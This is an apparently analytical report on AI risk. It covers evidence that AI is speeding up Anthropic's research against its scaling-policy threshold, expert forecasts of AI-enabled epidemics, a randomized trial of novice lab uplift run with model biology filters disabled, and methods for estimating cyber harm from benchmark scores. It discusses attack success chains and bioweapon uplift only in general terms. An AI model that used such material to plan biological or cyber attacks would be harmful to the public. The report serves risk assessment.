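According to Naam's summary of work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and their analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI. Todd found earlier in 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI, and more revenue can pay for more compute.

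These accounts conflict less than they appear to from their percentages, because they answer different questions. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI had given its researchers more to test, METR could reasonably count the result as AI's contribution. Tadepalli asks how much faster research would have become if AI had improved but research compute had stayed on its old trend. To choose between the answers, outsiders would need to know how fast Anthropic's research compute grew before and after October 2025.

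This difference matters most for forecasts of the years ahead. If the speed-up needs ever more compute for experiments, it will weaken when the supply of chips tightens, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model. If AI labour can produce the speed-up without much extra compute, each generation of models could speed up work on the next. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and has little confidence in that conclusion.

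Some extrapolations assume that no bottleneck will appear. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive projection implies superintelligence within a year. Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. These dates are again close to those of *AI 2027*. They also depend as heavily on the growth of the multiplier as the original forecast did, and only about a year of data supports the new estimate.

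### Anthropic's own threshold

The dispute over causes also affects a safety commitment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, capabilities must be progressing, or expected to progress, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

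In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and considered a higher factor plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

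In its stock market listing documents, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Her argument about speed is fairly good, although 1.9 is just below two and the threshold compares progress with the fastest earlier rate, not an average one. Her argument about the cause is open to Tadepalli's objection, since extra compute for experiments is one of the "other inputs". However, the word "plausibly" makes the threshold easier to meet, and even Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for a substantial share.

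McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against the policy. An estimate of how fast Anthropic's compute for experiments has grown would help settle the dispute more than another benchmark average would.

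## Expert forecasts of biological risk and a laboratory trial

AI developers' safety policies set thresholds for help with biological weapons as well as for faster research. Experts' forecasts of the biological danger have been both too low and too high. In April 2025 an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a difficult test, which most experts had not expected until after 2030. That summer, models gave novices in a laboratory much less help than experts had predicted.

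### From a virology test to an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* presents forecasts from 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, recruited the experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a biological engineering consortium, think tanks, and workshops on AI and biosecurity. More than half had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. People who attend such workshops may worry more than other biologists. However, the institute chose the superforecasters for their record on geopolitical questions, and their answers were similar to the experts'.

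Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then repeated the estimate for 13 scenarios, each assuming that tests in early 2026 had shown a particular AI capability. They also considered safeguards in some scenarios.

| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| Models match a top team on a virology test | 1.5% |
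| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with model safeguards and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

An annual risk of 0.3% means one such epidemic about every 330 years on average, and 1.5% means one about every 67 years. The safeguards in the last row are protections against users who try to trick a model into answering, and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA check customers and orders. The experts thought these measures would remove most of the added risk.

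The test in the second row, the Virology Capabilities Test from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about problems that come up in experiments. About three dozen leading experts who took parts of it averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The scenario required a model to match the best of five teams of virologists. Most participants thought this would happen after 2030, and they expected most of the other capabilities between 2030 and 2040. Within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the team. Another of the 13 capabilities, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats, had probably arrived as well.

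The late dates help explain why the first number in the table is so low. A consistent forecaster's overall risk must be at least as large as the part that comes from futures in which models pass the test:

0.3% ≥ p × 1.5%

where p is the chance of a pass by early 2026. This forecaster could therefore give a pass at most a 20% chance. Group medians do not have to obey the rule exactly, but the implied doubt fits the dates that participants gave. After o3's result, anyone who held both views should have moved their estimate towards 1.5%.

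The 1.5% estimate warrants caution, though. The world would be in far more danger if half of all non-experts could make influenza virus than if a model had answered 322 questions well, yet the median expert gave the first scenario a slightly lower risk. The difference between the medians is small and may be noise, but experts seem to have had only a rough sense of how much each capability mattered, and to have settled on "about five times worse" for several of them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* separately estimates that the annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI made an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates capable of such work and also helped with planning an attack.

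### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had received four hours of training in using language models.

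The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The trial had five tasks, which together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

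| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

Hong and colleagues chose the outcome in the last row as their main measure before the trial began. The number of people who succeeded differed by one between the two groups, which is nowhere near statistically significant. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

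The other rows are a little more favourable to the models. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference. One significant result among so many comparisons is weak evidence, but people with models also did better on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the staff tracked. These steps aren't independent, since people who reach a late step have usually passed the earlier ones, but the pattern would be surprising if the models were useless.

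After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that the AI models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, though a small harm is possible.

Successes were also concentrated in a few people. Only participants who had grown cells successfully could attempt to produce the virus. Four or five people in each group completed the core tasks, but only about two would have if success at producing the virus had been unrelated to success at assembling DNA. The trial was meant to measure the danger of an attack, which needs only one very capable person, and the average result among novices is weak evidence of what the most capable few can do.

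### The forecasts were too high, for different reasons

Before the trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists on what share of each trial group would complete all three core tasks (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Median forecast | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
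|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups. Hong and colleagues had also been too optimistic. They had chosen the size of the trial by assuming that 19% of participants would succeed without models and 40% with them.

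The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, but this is not a simple case of generalists beating specialists, because the virologists expected the smallest relative benefit from AI (last column). Their large error was in overestimating the novices. They thought almost a third could do the work with only the internet, when about one in fifteen could, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their own first months were. The superforecasters estimated the novices' success rate without AI almost exactly, but expected the models to double it.

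These results are uncertain because the survey included only 17 virologists. Parry and colleagues found no difference between the groups that was significant at the 5% level. When they resampled the answers, the order of the groups stayed the same more than 75% of the time, so there is a fair chance that a new survey would produce a different order.

The trial was also small, but large enough to reject the forecasts for the group with models. If the true success rate had been 27%, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been about 0.4%. The gap between the groups is less certain. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6 in favour of the models. That excludes the 15-point benefit implied by the overall medians and, narrowly,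 the superforecasters' 8 points.

### What the result did to estimates of outbreak risk

The same forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results and seeing one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's results best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

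These changes are tiny compared with the disagreement among the forecasters. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold range. Their answers were much closer together in the second round. Better evidence may have brought them closer, or people may have moved towards the group. We can't tell which from the survey, because participants received the evidence and information about the group's views at the same time.

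The starting figure of 0.3% equals the baseline in the institute's earlier study, although o3 had by then passed the virology test that earlier participants expected to raise the risk to 1.5%. The participants were not all the same, and the second study defined an outbreak slightly more broadly, which should have pushed the number up. One likely explanation is that people who imagined a model passing the test in early 2026 also imagined much faster AI progress in general. When a model did pass and daily life looked the same, the score seemed less alarming. If so, the earlier estimate of how much passing the test would raise the risk did not hold the first time a model passed.

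Forecasters also said that if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would only about double the estimated risk of an outbreak. That is reasonable, since a laboratory result doesn't change how many people want to cause an epidemic, and some of the risk comes from accidents at professional laboratories.

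The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. They predicted that 7% of people with models would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The forecast rises very little over those four years, even though the field had recently expected models to reach virology scores five years later than they did.

### Why good answers gave so little help

A model can score well on a test by answering well-written questions, but a novice using it in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe the problem to the model, judge its answer and then carry it out by hand. The novice can fail at any of these steps even if the model knows the subject perfectly.

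A novice's first difficulty is knowing what to ask a model. In the virology test, experts had already written the questions in technical language and included the relevant details. Hindustan Times reports that novices who took the test with the help of models scored 28%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The comparison is rough because the novices may have used older models, but it suggests that even without laboratory work, people pass on only part of the information a model can provide.

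Participants in the trial had similar problems. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images. Using the models more did not make people more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with access to models came to think the models helped less, while those without access grew more convinced that models would have helped.

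*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and check the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the benefit, but they could test this on only one task, and all their participants had little experience.

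Materials were another obstacle. People with models submitted their first requests sooner than the internet group, but both groups' requests were correct about equally often. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

Laboratory work also requires manual skill. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that written instructions are the easy part of biology, and that people learn the rest from a mentor over years of small failures. Even moving a drop of liquid correctly can take a student dozens of attempts. If she is right, better models will not help novices much. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that her argument treats very different skills as one. They say people can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, and only the judgement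 needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years.

The trial's results partly support each side. About four fifths of the novices learned to handle small amounts of liquid to the required accuracy, and more than half of the internet group grew cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because it depends on practised technique. Both results favour Jia and colleagues. But hardly anybody completed the whole sequence in eight weeks.

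### How much of the failure was the models' fault?

A later analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations suggests that the null result is less likely to last. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrated on DNA assembly, the only task at which the group with models did worse. Part of that task is done on a computer before the lab work begins, so the models should have been good at it.

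In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, which seemed to show that manual skill was the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several materials, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones.

| Participants with models | Number |
|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
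| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The success rate on the practical part was 21% among the original 56 people and 41% among the 29 who could have succeeded. The second figure may be too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the others would have done with the right plan. Even so, more than half of the 60 people failed before manual skill could affect the outcome, partly because of incorrect advice from the models.

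Manual skill improves slowly, but developers release better models every few months. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. These improvements are the best reason to doubt the forecast of 7% for a repeat in 2026. They don't prove that the effect would be larger, because people who get past one obstacle may fail at the next. In the trial, people with models were ahead at almost every step of this task, but not at the last one.

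### What the trial leaves open

So few participants succeeded that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if the models had truly raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. For a rise to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. By a standard approximation, the trial would have needed roughly 350 people in each group, instead of about 76, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling.

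The models tested were also behind the frontier by the time the results came out in February 2026. For most of the trial, the newest model available to participants dated from the first half of 2025, and they got access to GPT-5 only two weeks before the end. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), counts four frontier model launches during the trial.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants received a working laboratory and all the materials, they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project, and the virus was simpler to produce than influenza. The models also had their biological filters switched off. The trial was harder in other ways, because real attackers could take more than eight weeks, work as a team, get help from other people, or already know some biology. Nobody knows which set of differences matters more, and METR's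 author does not claim to know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect outside the laboratory.

Models seem to help novices much more with work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a 2026 experiment in which novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of biosecurity tasks that required no laboratory. A forecaster would expect a large uplift based on that experiment alone, but almost none based on the laboratory trial alone. An attacker has to do both kinds of work, so the laboratory work limits how much models help for now.

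### Precaution and a null result

In 2025, before the trial's results were available, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions against biological misuse. They said they did so because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. Under policies like theirs, a developer can treat a model as having reached a risk level without showing that it has.

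This is compatible with the trial. The companies asked whether they could exclude serious help, while Hong and colleagues looked for an average benefit to novices and did not detect one. Their interval for the core tasks still included a success rate 2.6 times as high as with the internet alone. A company that had seen the result in advance could have lowered its estimate of the danger and still truthfully said that it could not rule the danger out.

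The two possible errors also differ greatly in the harm they would cause. If we take the experts' figures at face value and assume only a 10% chance that unprotected models raise the annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5%, the expected increase is 0.12 percentage points, or at least 120 deaths a year for an epidemic that kills 100,000 or more. The safeguards take engineering time and sometimes block legitimate scientists. Blocking scientists is a serious problem that will grow as models become more useful for medicine, but a developer can reduce it by adjusting the filters.

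Timing is another reason to act early. METR's author points out that developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, whereas this trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run. Filters also take months to build and improve, so a developer that waited for a positive trial would have to improvise safeguards it already needed. A developer that keeps a model's parameters private can tighten or relax its protections later, but it cannot take back parameters it has published, so it needs good evidence before publishing them.

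A company could use this reasoning indefinitely to restrict whatever it liked, because "we cannot rule it out" would remain true after almost any affordable trial. Developers should therefore announce in advance which results would lead them to raise or lower the level. METR's author suggests deciding early what findings should trigger stronger safeguards, and developers should do the same for findings that would justify relaxing safeguards.

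Developers have so far become more cautious. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were expanding their biological testing and access controls. All three have programmes that vet users before giving them access to advanced capabilities. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told the newspaper that he anticipated a sudden jump in AI's biological abilities, like Claude Mythos's jump in hacking, and potentially a large bioweapon incident within a year. He gave no probability, so his warning can't be compared with the forecasters' 0.2%.

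### Later trials

Evidence from newer models is limited. In November 2026, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* described a trial in which 20 novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using the Chinese model Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. One person in the Kimi group scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total, so replacing a single participant could reverse the comparison.

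Reflection's trial measured what Beam would add for somebody who could already use Kimi K3. It did not measure uplift in the usual sense, because it had no group with only the internet. The comparison makes sense for a developer deciding whether to release a model, but a series of such comparisons could miss a growing danger if each new model were only slightly more helpful than the last.

Test designers are trying to narrow the gap by making benchmarks more like everyday lab work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI says older benchmarks rely on images and charts selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. The new tasks should better indicate whether a model can interpret a failed experiment, but they do not test whether a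 novice would notice the failure and ask about it.

Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, though the trials are at an early stage. Repeating the 2025 design would be more useful to forecasters, because they have already predicted 7% for it and the novices' success rate without AI is now known.

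## From cyber benchmarks to a probability of harm

A network break-in, like the laboratory work that most of the novices failed to complete, requires several steps to succeed in a row. A list of the steps a model can perform is therefore a poor guide to how often it would succeed at a break-in. Harm depends on that success rate, but also on how many people try and how much damage they do. Researchers have built methods for estimating harm from cyber benchmark scores, but the estimates still depend on the judgement of very few experts. The release of Claude Mythos Preview was not a fair test of these estimates, because Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations.

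### Four steps out of five

Suppose an attack has five necessary steps. A model succeeds at four of them 90% of the time and at the fifth 10% of the time. A checklist that counts the steps at which the model is strong gives it 80%. If the steps are independent, the model completes the attack with probability

0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.066, or 6.6%.

A second model that succeeds at each step 60% of the time would complete 7.8% of its attempts, slightly more than the first. But with a pass mark of 80% per step, the second model would score zero on the checklist.

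The checklist is also a poor guide to which improvements matter. Perfecting one of the first model's strong steps raises its completion rate from 6.6% to 7.3%, while improving its weak step to 90% raises the rate to 59%.

Multiplying the steps can make a forecaster too complacent, however, because attackers can try again or get help.

| What the attacker does | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Makes one attempt with the model alone | 6.6% |
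| Makes ten independent attempts | 49% |
| Makes one attempt, with up to ten tries at the weak step | 43% |
| Has a skilled person do the weak step, with 90% success | 59% |
| Keeps trying, but half of all failures end the campaign | 12% |

Retries help only if failures are partly due to chance. A model may fail some tasks every time, as METR found with GPT-5, and ten tries at such a task are no better than one. In the last row, an alert defender removes most of the benefit of retrying.

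Human help may matter more than retries. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggests that AI-assisted hacking may depend less on full autonomy than on how well people direct the models and check their results. If so, a forecaster who assumes the model works alone could underestimate the attacker's chances ninefold, as the first and fourth rows show.

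### From a chain of steps to annual damage

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has developed the most detailed public method for estimating cyber risk from benchmark scores. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) starts with a harm scenario, which specifies an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The researchers narrowed 560 possible combinations to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Two of the nine cover attacks on critical infrastructure, which includes water utilities.

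The expected damage per year in each scenario is

R = N × A × P × D

where N is the number of attackers, A the number of attempts each makes in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D the damage from a successful attack. If AI raised each of the four by half, expected damage would rise fivefold. Errors multiply in the same way, so four estimates that are each twice too high give a total 16 times too high.

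To estimate P, the researchers divide the attack into steps, using a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 kinds. Where every step is necessary, they multiply the steps' chances of success, each conditional on success at the step before. Where an attacker can try alternatives one after another, they calculate the chance that at least one works. If two independent ways in have chances of 30% and 40%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58%. An attacker who can try only one has a 30% or 40% chance, depending on which.

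The researchers first use incident reports, case studies and published statistics to estimate all these quantities for a world without useful AI. A security expert then reviews the estimates. To test this review, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that the review can catch large errors, though they tested only one person.

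Next, they choose a benchmark as an indicator for each quantity. Cybench consists of 40 security puzzles, and its designers recorded how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark. For each task, they ask experts how likely an attacker with full access to a model would be to succeed at this step if that task were the hardest the model could reliably solve. A forecaster can then find the hardest task that a new model solves and use the experts' risk estimate for that task.

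Finally, a computer simulation combines the answers. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from the range that expert gave, and calculates the damage. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of expected annual damage, which the researchers can compare with the distribution for a world without AI. Each repetition uses only one expert's ranges because someone who expects many attackers may also expect a high success rate, and mixing experts would lose that connection.

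### How the experts answer

SaferAI collects the estimates with the IDEA protocol, a variant of the Delphi method. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The letters of IDEA stand for four stages:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the material and makes a private first estimate.
2. Discuss: the group compares estimates, clears up ambiguous wording and shares evidence.
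3. Estimate: each expert makes a second private estimate.
4. Aggregate: the researchers combine the second estimates mathematically.

The discussion is not supposed to produce a consensus. If people still disagree afterwards, the spread of their answers becomes part of the result.

For each question, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. For example, an expert might give a low of 20%, a high of 50%, a best guess of 30%, and 80% confidence in that range. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence.

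### A pilot with five usable experts

SaferAI had tried the procedure in a pilot study, which Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. The pilot covered a single step, developing and deploying malicious software, in a scenario where a criminal group attacks a large American company. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI.

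The researchers invited 20 specialists in AI and cybersecurity, and 11 accepted. Seven answered every question, but two of them had misunderstood what they were estimating, which left five usable sets of answers. In an online workshop, the experts considered five Cybench tasks that had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. They had 15 minutes per task, including five for discussion.

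| Model available to the criminals | Estimated chance of success at the step |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| The models of the time | 30–35% |
| A model that solves the hardest Cybench tasks | 40–65% |

If the other steps stay the same, the change in the last row multiplies the chance of a successful attack by 1.6 to 2.6. Even a perfect model could only quadruple that chance by helping with this step, because the criminals already complete it a quarter of the time.

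That last range is wide in large part because two discussion groups disagreed. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them greatly. The other replied that the puzzles are isolated exercises, while real operations involve many connected problems. It also argued that few criminals know how to use a model well.

Murray and colleagues published the individual answers. On the fourth task, discussion brought the experts within each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 to 25 percentage points. The first group's estimates were 40%, 55% and 60% before talking and 55%, 60% and 60% afterwards. The second group began at 32% and 35%, and both members ended at 33%. The average of all five final answers is 48%, an estimate that none of the experts gave.

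With so few people this could be chance, but it raises a concern about the protocol. IDEA is not supposed to push people towards agreement, but here it seems to have done so twice, in different directions. Some participants also felt pressure to raise their answers with each task, because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Others asked how good the company's defences were and how long the criminals had, which the scenario did not specify. The researchers concluded that more puzzles of the same kind would not help. They wanted tests closer to real operations, such as controlled trials of uplift.

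### Nine scenarios, mostly with simulated experts

In the full version, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues estimated risk in all nine scenarios at two levels of AI ability. The first was the best level at the time, which meant solving about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The second was that of a hypothetical model that solves every task in both.

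Human experts are scarce, and the method takes a lot of their time. The researchers approached 43 and recruited nine, who each had to answer about 50 four-part questions twice. These covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which attackers lock up a victim's data until the victim pays. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

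According to these estimates, the AI available at the time increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and a model that solved both benchmarks would increase it much further. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

That advice is sound, because the simulated experts differ from real ones on the estimates that most affect total risk. On the small-business scenario, which both groups estimated, their probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying three quantities that are each 70% too low gives a total about 37 times too low. In the actual results, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times as high as the simulated experts' estimates.

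The two scenarios in which AI seemed to *reduce* the risk were espionage by top state agencies and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible. But part of the reduction is an artefact of the arithmetic. For quantities, the method calculates the average as

average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

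where the lowest and highest values are the ends of a range fitted to the expert's answers. Suppose the estimate without AI has a best guess of 100 attacks and a range of 50 to 600, which gives an average of 175. A simulated expert who keeps the best guess of 100 but narrows the range to 50 to 160 gets an average of 102. Expected damage falls by more than 40% although nobody has lowered the best guess. The simulated experts often narrowed lopsided ranges in this way.

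The AI of the time raised estimated risk most for phishing by amateurs. The benchmarks are least relevant to this scenario, since neither tests the ability to deceive people. The simulated experts justified the increase by pointing out that models can write personalised emails, which they knew without a benchmark score. The link between score and risk is therefore very weak here.

The human experts had lapses too. One gave a value three times lower than the figure for a world without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure, and another gave the same answer for every task from the easiest to the hardest. Each expert should also have stated more uncertainty when their answer was further from the others', but the correlation between stated uncertainty and this distance averaged only 0.38.

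Several simplifications probably make the estimates too low. The method leaves out the possibility that a higher success rate attracts more attackers, and it handles rare, enormous losses poorly. Its assumptions that attackers can get around every safeguard and that defenders don't improve make the estimates too high. These errors may partly offset one another, but nobody knows by how much.

### Cheaper substitutes

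Controlled trials measure uplift more directly than expert estimates do, but they are too slow to repeat for every new model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* therefore proposes a regression that reuses the results of past trials. The paper defines the uplift ratio as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it, and would predict this ratio from public benchmarks:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

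where U is the uplift ratio, each B is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight estimated from past trials. Developers could then predict uplift for every new model and run human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction was high.

This would be much faster than a new trial for each model, but it is still a proposal, and there is hardly any data to fit it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists nine public uplift studies, which together yielded nine ratios, from 0.94 to 2.5, all for biological tasks. The one hacking study, with 62 volunteers at Meta, yielded no ratio. Several weights fitted to nine numbers would be close to meaningless, and the biology trials are no guide to hacking.

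The ratio becomes infinite when nobody succeeds without AI. The paper would treat that as a sign that the model has given people a new ability, but in a small trial, an infinite ratio can just as easily result from bad luck. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, as in the biology trial, a group of ten people has about an even chance of no successes.

Safety benchmarks could at least measure how bad a failure would be, but few do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. In 79% of the 210, the main or only result was a pass rate.

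A pass rate also leaves out how often the situation arises. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 15.2% of requests for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. Because requests for sexual content are far more common, their formula gives about one failure in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content, an 800-fold difference. (The paper prints a lower rate for sexual content than its formula gives.) These rates don't measure harm, since one failure about self-harm may be much worse than many about sexual content.

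### Asking 272 experts for the final number

Another approach is to skip the chain and ask experts directly how likely a catastrophe is. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. It covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and experts judged the severity of those in their own field. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

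For weapons and cyberattacks, experts gave, on average, a 21% chance of a catastrophe within five years, with a 95% interval of 15% to 27.5%. Their average estimate was 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year, more than 20 times the 0.2% that the Forecasting Research Institute's participants gave for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028.

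The two figures cover different events, which could explain much of the gap. The Delphi category combines hacking with every kind of weapon, and its financial threshold is a tenth of the outbreak survey's. SaferAI's researchers estimate that cybercrime already causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so an expert could reach $100 billion by assuming that AI makes ordinary fraud and extortion somewhat worse. Another expert may have imagined a million deaths. The average combines their forecasts, although a government would prepare for the two outcomes very differently.

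Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and caution against combining them. The categories overlap, and a single disaster could belong to several. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Treating those risks as independent would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but that total would count the same danger many times, which is another form of the checklist error.

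### Claude Mythos Preview as a test

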